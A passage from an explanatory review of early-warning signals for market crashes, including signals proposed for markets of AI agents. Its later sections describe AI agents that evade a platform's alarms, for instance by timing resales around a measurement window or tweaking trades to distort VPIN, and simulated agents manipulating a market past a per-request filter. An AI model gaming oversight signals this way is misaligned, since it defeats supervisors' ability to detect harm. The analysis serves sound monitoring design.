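The same paper reports that agents working without any cross-checking "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' text. Teams got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. The amplification measure didn't significantly predict performance once Kim, Gu and colleagues took account of efficiency and other factors.

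Outside information helps more reliably than another opinion. When Yu and colleagues let one well-chosen agent in each team consult retrieved documents, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and the teams processed 16% more text. Giving the documents to every agent required processing considerably more text and did little or no better on two of the three models. A retrieved document can also be wrong, and it does the most damage if every agent reads it.

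Reid and colleagues explain the success of coding agents in a similar way. A program can test whether code works, so mistakes show up quickly, both in training and in use. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to judge it, and a long-range plan has no known correct answer to check it against. In the repair formula, a failed test raises r for every agent that reads it, even one that shares the blind spots of the code's author, because the agent doesn't have to find the mistake unaided. But a test covers only what its writer thought of, and a model that writes both the code and the tests may leave the same case out of both.

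The speed of the outside check also matters. In Ang and colleagues' system, an agent compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' instructions, which is a real outside check but a very slow one. The portfolio has an expected return of 6.9% a year and a volatility of 7.5%, so the average return over T years has a standard error of about 7.5/√T percentage points. It would take about 225 years of returns to show, with a margin of two standard errors, that the forecast was one percentage point too high. Separate forecasts for 18 types of asset provide more evidence, though not 18 times as much, because many of those assets rise and fall together. If the agent rewrote the others' instructions after each year's returns, it would mostly be responding to chance.

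## Warning signals and how well they have worked

Checking prices or finished work against reality can take a long time, so researchers have also looked for warning signals, which are measurable quantities that change early enough before a breakdown for someone to act. Researchers have tested several on financial markets, mostly with disappointing results. Others might suit populations of AI agents better, but hardly anyone has tested them.

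### Critical slowing down

A system that is about to lose its stability should recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose x is the distance between a price and its normal level. By the next day a fraction a of that distance remains, and a new random shock arrives:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

If the shocks have variance σ², the variance V of x settles where V = a²V + σ², which gives

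V = σ² / (1 − a²)

At a = 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears within a day, and V is 1.3σ². At a = 0.95, it takes almost two weeks for half to disappear, and V is 10.3σ². At a = 1, disturbances never fade. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one day's distance and the next day's, equals a. So both variance and autocorrelation should rise as a market approaches the point where it becomes unstable.

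For agents that put a weight w on their principals' own valuations and the rest on the last market price, a is 1 − w. If w slowly fell from 0.5 to 0.05, both signs should appear, and an observer could notice them without knowing what the good was worth. But researchers usually measure x from the price's own moving average. When a price drifts away from value over many months, its moving average drifts too, so this method would miss slow decoupling.

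*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the idea for systems ranging from ecosystems to the climate and financial markets. It suggested that such signals might be common to many kinds of system, but left open whether highly complex real systems would show them.

#### Tests on stock-market crashes

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) looked for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. It removed the long-run trend and tracked each measure over the 250 trading days before each crash. Variance rose strongly every time, but autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Two other US indices and the main German and British ones gave broadly similar results.

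In the formula, variance can rise because either a or σ rises. The increase from 1.3σ² to 10.3σ² is nearly eightfold, and shocks 2.8 times as large would produce the same increase with no change in a. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the shocks grew while the markets stayed well away from any tipping point.

That doesn't rule out endogenous risk, because in daily data σ includes any feedback that finishes within the day. If the loop gain of this within-day feedback rose from zero to 0.64, daily shocks would also become 2.8 times as large. Guttal and colleagues report similar results with one-minute data for some of the crashes, but trading programs can react in much less than a minute.

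Rising variance has a mixed record as a warning signal. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which it rose very strongly. They matched nine of these to a crash or a smaller crisis and counted seven as false alarms. By the dates they list, the 16 periods covered about 22 of the 115 years. Counting some of the nine as successes is also generous. One warning of the 1929 crash ended in May 1927, and the warning for the crash of March 2000 began in December 1995. An investor who sold at the start of that warning would have missed more than four years of rising prices.

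In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) applied three measures to six financial series before four crises, once with 200 days of data and once with 500. Simple tests made almost every trend look significant, but many pointed downwards. These tests are misleading here because each estimate shares most of its data with the one before, so Diks and colleagues compared each trend with trends in artificial price series made by reshuffling daily returns.

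Only two of the 36 results then passed the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce. One was an artefact of how the software grouped the data. The other was a rise in autocorrelation before October 1987, which held up under many choices of smoothing and window length but became a fall when Diks and colleagues used 500 days of data. They suggest several reasons for the poor result, including that share prices normally behave much like a random walk, so autocorrelation is already close to 1 and has little room to rise.

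Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets*, reached the opposite conclusion and reported several signs of slowing down around a bubble linked to the worldwide financial crisis. But we can't learn from one bubble how often the same signs appear when nothing goes wrong.

#### Seven crypto cascades

Crypto futures are a closer match to markets of automated agents, because exchanges close indebted traders' positions by rule. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) studied seven cascades of forced selling in Bitcoin futures on the exchange Binance, trying 39 combinations of smoothing, window length and days of data for each. The table shows the share of combinations in which autocorrelation rose significantly before the cascade. Open interest is the value of all outstanding contracts, and the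 last column uses the ratio of buying to selling by traders who accept the best available price.

| Cascade | Price | Open interest | Buying relative to selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% | no data |
| November 2022 | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% | 74% |

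Before the October 2025 cascade, the largest of the seven, warning signs appeared in order flow and borrowing but not in the price. The reverse was true in August 2024, so studying only the largest cascade would have been misleading. The two cascades without a price signal both followed sudden tariff news, while the April 2025 cascade, which had one, followed a tariff announcement whose date traders knew in advance. Garcia Seuma suggests that slowing down appears only when a market has time to drift towards instability. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known and is based on only two exceptions.

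The price signal may also be weaker than it looks. The study appears to use the simple significance test that made almost everything look significant in Diks and colleagues' data, and it didn't check how often the price signal appears in ordinary periods.

It did check another measure, the ratio of buying to selling, against ordinary periods. The ratio became steadier before all six cascades that had data. It also became steadier in about half of the 300 ordinary periods, but in four of the six cascades the effect was stronger than in 95% of the ordinary periods. Garcia Seuma regards this as a real tendency that is too weak to warn of any particular cascade.

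### One-sided order flow

A market maker loses money by trading with people who know more than it does. If nearly all incoming orders are sales, the sellers may have bad news, and a firm that keeps buying from them will be left with contracts that lose value. Traders call such order flow toxic. The best-known measure of toxicity is VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. In the version that became famous after the Flash Crash, the calculation has four steps:

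1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, such as 40,000 E-mini contracts, about a fiftieth of a normal day.
2. Divide the volume in each bucket into buys and sells, according to whether the price rose or fell in each minute.
3. Calculate each bucket's imbalance, |buys − sells| / volume.
4. Average the imbalance over the last 50 buckets.

A bucket with 26,000 buys and 14,000 sells has an imbalance of 12,000/40,000, or 0.3.

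*The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) reported that VPIN had captured rising toxicity in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010. The paper proposed a tradable contract based on VPIN, so that market makers could monitor their risk and insure against it instead of leaving the market.

#### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from the exchange's data on E-mini trades since January 2008. On the day of the crash, it rose from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before prices collapsed, and it reached a record high only after the crash was over. It had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, without a flash crash.

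VPIN's record high was largely a by-product of fast trading. The method labels all of a minute's trades as buys if the price ended that minute higher than the previous one, and as sells if it ended lower. A bucket that takes ten minutes to fill contains a mix of labels that partly cancel out. If the labels were random and the minutes equally busy, the average imbalance would be 0.25 with ten minutes to a bucket, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. In Andersen and Bondarenko's example, the same sequence of trades has an imbalance of zero at normal speed and 1 at six times that speed. During the Flash Crash and its aftermath, buckets filled in under a minute for about a quarter of an hour, so VPIN had to rise sharply whatever the actual balance of buying and selling. Hot-potato trading would also have raised VPIN by filling buckets faster, even though hardly any contracts found a lasting owner.

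When Andersen and Bondarenko labelled equal blocks of volume instead of minutes, high readings went with lower volatility, not higher. The readings also depended on which trade began the first bucket. Across 400 starting points, readings for the same moment on the day of the crash could differ by almost 20%.

In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara presented VPIN as a useful indicator of short-term volatility and introduced another way to classify trades, which uses the size of each price change as well as its direction. In Andersen and Bondarenko's tests, this version of VPIN explained 39% of the variation in volatility over the next 50 buckets, against 8% for the original. Trading volume alone explained 34%, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, explained 78%.

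The two sides never agreed. In a rejoinder also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara protested that they didn't advocate the method or draw the conclusions their critics attacked, and said that independent research supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko's reply, *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, circulated as a working paper in 2013, before the rejoinder appeared in print. They argued that VPIN adds nothing to a volatility forecast that accounts for current volume and volatility.

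The critics have the better case on the narrower question of whether VPIN gave a usable warning on 6 May. Even the newer version of VPIN had been higher on 49 earlier days than it was before the crash. Order flow may still contain useful information. When Andersen and Bondarenko let buys in one bucket offset sells in another, the average showed net selling growing from about 1 p.m. New York time and rising markedly just after 2 p.m., half an hour before the crash began. They warn that this measure may simply follow the falling price.

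### Self-excitation

Trades and price changes come in bursts, partly because each one prompts others. In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a model of such processes, which seismologists use for aftershocks. Outside events set off price changes at a background rate μ, and each change directly sets off n more on average. The number n is the branching ratio. As long as it is below 1,

average rate of price changes = μ / (1 − n)

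This is the multiplier from the models of forced selling, applied to the number of price changes instead of their size. If outside news causes 30 price changes an hour and n is 0.7, there will be 100 changes an hour, 70 of them set off by earlier changes. So n is also the share of activity that is endogenous, which a supervisor would very much want to know.

In 2012, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated n, the share of E-mini price changes that they did not trace to outside information, for 1998 to 2010. It rose from roughly 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. Trading became much more automated over the same years.

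A year later, Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud analysed the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout. Their model allowed a price change to have effects for days, whereas the earlier study had used short windows and assumed that effects faded quickly. Suppose each price change triggers 0.95 others on average throughout the period, but faster trading raises the number that occur within a few minutes from 0.3 in 1998 to 0.7 later. A method that looks only a few minutes ahead would give an estimate that rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although the true ratio hasn't changed. Hardiman and colleagues did find that reactions had become faster.

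Filimonov and Sornette replied that long windows have the opposite fault and put n too close to 1. Trading is busier on some days and at some hours for reasons unrelated to earlier trades, and a model with a constant background rate counts this extra trading as part of a chain reaction. Neither side can observe which trade caused which, so the estimate depends on assumptions about the background rate and how long reactions last.

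Neither result gives much warning. A ratio that stays near 1 for 14 years can't show when trouble will come, and one that rises over a decade can show only that a market has become more reactive. The count of price changes also ignores direction, so a price that goes up a tick and down again 50 times adds 100 changes without moving away from its value. *Early warning signs of financial market turmoils* used Hawkes's model for the more modest purpose of dating the start of turbulent periods, which other indicators then try to predict. Nagaraj and Lee apply the same mathematics to faults that spread among AI agents, but they use no data from real systems.

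### Signals for populations of agents

None of these signals uses information about who is trading or why. A platform that runs an agent market could record much more, including every owner of an item and whether anybody received it. It would have to examine sequences of transactions, because a harmful sequence can consist of individually acceptable steps. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) showed this with simulated agents instructed to manipulate a market. Some of their schemes continued even though a filter checked each financial request.

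One possible warning signal is the **ratio of gross trading to net change in holdings**. If agents make 1,000 bicycle sales in a week, but only 50 bicycles have a different owner at the end of the week than at the start, the ratio is 20. In a market where people buy bicycles to ride, it should be close to 1. In the last 14 seconds before the 2010 trading pause, the fastest traders' ratio was about 135. But their ratio is high on quiet days too, so an alarm would have to detect departures from its usual level. Regulators calculated the 2010 figures afterwards, and nobody seems to have tested the ratio as a warning.

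**The share of transactions that end with a human user or a delivered good** has only been proposed as a warning signal. If each item is sold five times and only the last sale is to a user, 20% of sales end with a user. A fall in this share would suggest that agents are increasingly buying to resell, which can support a bubble when they expect prices to rise. But wholesalers also resell, so a longer supply chain could lower the share harmlessly. Measurement is also delayed, since the platform must wait to learn whether the buyer keeps the item. Stocks and other securities involve no delivery to a user.

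Researchers can measure the **correlation of agents' errors** before anything goes wrong, by giving models the same questions with known answers. It is the only one of these four signals that has been tested as a predictor, though only in simulation. In Kohli's 240 simulated markets, where the fragility index did best, the variability of agents' total trading explained 35% of the variation in later market-wide losses, and the agents' share of the market explained 23%. The similarity of agents' views explained 12%, and markets with more similar views tended to have smaller losses. The correlation between agents' trades explained 1%.

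Kohli tried to predict a fall in the whole market, which came mostly from automatic risk rules. Correlated errors should be a better guide to mispriced individual goods and to faulty work that passes review, but nobody has tested them as a warning of either. Laboratory measurements may also understate how correlated errors are among agents that all watch the same price.

**The gap between the agents' value and an independently checked one** measures decoupling directly. In a workflow, a firm could have a qualified person examine a random sample of approved reports. If 5% of approvals are normally wrong, a weekly sample of 200 should contain about 10 wrong ones, give or take 3. If the error rate doubles, the sample should contain about 20, which is unlikely to happen by chance at the normal rate. In a sample of 50, the expected number would rise only from about 2.5 to 5, and 5 wrong approvals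 would turn up fairly often by chance even at the normal rate.

Prices are harder to check than product quality. An inspector can buy a product and test it, but a surveyor who values a house from recent sales is relying on the market's own prices. Experimenters routinely measure the gap between price and underlying value, but they use it to score a market afterwards, not to predict what will happen next. It would have been little use in the mixed AI markets that were calm for half a session before a bubble formed. Ordinary volatility can't replace such checks either, since it barely changed in Kohli's simulations while losses in the worst weeks grew.

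### Why most alarms are false

Crises are rare, so even a good signal will mostly sound when there isn't one. Suppose crises occur in 1% of weeks, and a signal sounds before 80% of them and in 5% of calm weeks. In 10,000 weeks,

- 100 weeks have a crisis, and the signal sounds for 80 of them
- 9,900 weeks are calm, and the signal sounds in 495 of them

The warning signal goes off 575 times and is correct 80 times, about 14%. A supervisor would get two or three false alarms a year and a correct one about every two and a half years.

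Reducing false alarms matters more than catching the remaining crises. Even if the signal caught every crisis, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct at the original hit rate, it could give false alarms in only 0.8% of calm weeks. If crises occur in one week in a thousand, less than 2% of the original signal's alarms are correct. Garcia Seuma's order-flow measure would have flagged four of six cascades at a threshold that 5% of ordinary periods cross. If crises occurred in 1% of weeks, about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

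An alarm that is right 14% of the time is still informative because it raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 1% to 14%. A response that would prevent the whole loss is worth making if the loss is more than about seven times the cost of responding. Asking people to check a few dozen trades would easily meet that condition, but closing the market for a day might not.

Requiring two signals to agree can help considerably. If the signals were independent and each performed as above, both would sound before 64% of crises and in only 0.25% of calm weeks, and 72% of joint alarms would be right. In practice, signals often use the same data. VPIN and trading volume tend to rise together, so their agreement adds little. AI monitors that run on the same model may also miss the same things, and Nagaraj and Lee derive a limit on detection that adding more monitors can't remove.

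The calculation also assumes that we know the hit rate, which requires a long record of crises. A signal that catches only half of all crashes still has a 6% chance of catching four out of four. A new kind of market may have had no crashes to count, and simulated crashes are useful only if the simulation fails in the same way as the real market.

### How early each signal changes

Some breakdowns may show no detectable signs in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined when risk builds up in simulations with language-model agents. They reran each simulation many times, replacing different combinations of the agents' actions with safe ones, to estimate how much each action had contributed to the final crisis. They then found when the accumulated risk reached 90% of the crisis threshold.

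In a simulated economy, that point usually came early, with 46% to 79% of the time before the crisis remaining on average, depending on the model. In a simulated stock market, 3% to 22% remained, and in a social network, at most 2%. A supervisor would have time to respond in an economy like the simulated one, but usually not in the stock market. The method can't serve as an alarm because it requires knowing how the simulation ended.

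| Signal | When it changes | Evidence as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of prices | Early in theory | Absent before most stock-market crashes; mixed in crypto |
| Variance of prices | Early, by months or years | Rose before major US crashes, with many false alarms |
| Correlation of agents' errors | Early, but no guide to timing | Poor predictor of market-wide losses in simulations |
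| Variability of agents' total trading | Early | Moderate predictor in simulations only |
| Branching ratio | Disputed | Estimates conflict; no established use as an alarm |
| Gross trading relative to net | Probably during the breakdown | Untested |
| VPIN | Mostly during the breakdown, with a peak afterwards | Weak once forecasts include volume and volatility |
| Share of sales that reach a user | Late, by at least the delivery time | Untested |
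| Gap to a checked value | After decoupling has begun | Used to score experiments, not to predict |

Whether a warning comes too late depends on the harm. A measure that changes only during a flash crash is too slow for a person to act on, but it could trigger an automatic pause. A gap that an inspector finds three weeks after it opened has already cost some buyers money, but finding it then is still valuable if it would otherwise have lasted for years.

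A fast warning doesn't help if nobody can stop the action. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, monitoring can't lower the chance of an irreversible disaster, but the proof assumes that review can never intercept the harmful action. That assumption may hold for a trade that settles in a millisecond, but a platform that holds large payments for an hour makes interception possible.

### Agents that respond to the signal

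A warning about a market crash can affect the crash itself, because traders react to it. Diks and colleagues describe markets as systems of "atoms that can think" and warn that news of an approaching crisis might cause a panic and bring the crisis on sooner. An agent that reads a public alarm in milliseconds has a reason to sell before slower investors do. If many agents follow the same alarm, a false one could start a real run, much as a false news report can, and then appear to have been right.

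Agents might also learn to keep a published measure low. VPIN's original formula, for example, labels all of a minute's trades as buys or sells based on the last price in that minute. After a minute of heavy selling, a trader could turn 9,000 recorded sells into 9,000 buys by buying a few contracts in the final second, if that lifted the price above the previous minute's last price. Andersen and Bondarenko note that a tradable VPIN contract would have to withstand this sort of manipulation.

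Agents can learn to evade a warning signal without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm trains its agent to earn profits and penalises it whenever a platform's alarm goes off. If the alarm responds to the ratio of gross to net trading over a week, the agent may learn to hold each bicycle until the count restarts and then resell it. The measured ratio falls, but the agents are still buying for resale. If such evasion halved the hit rate in the earlier calculation from 80% to 40%, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The signal's past performance would not show this decline, because the agents would have learned to evade the signal only after somebody began to act on it.

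Keeping the threshold secret would help for a while, but agents could infer it from when restrictions begin. Random inspection is harder to evade because an agent can't know which items an inspector will choose. Suppose a platform has 5,000 deliveries a week and an inspector checks a random 2% of them. If sellers' agents fake 200 deliveries, the chance that the inspector misses every fake is under 2%. If they fake only 20, the chance is about 67%, so small frauds would often go unnoticed in any one week.
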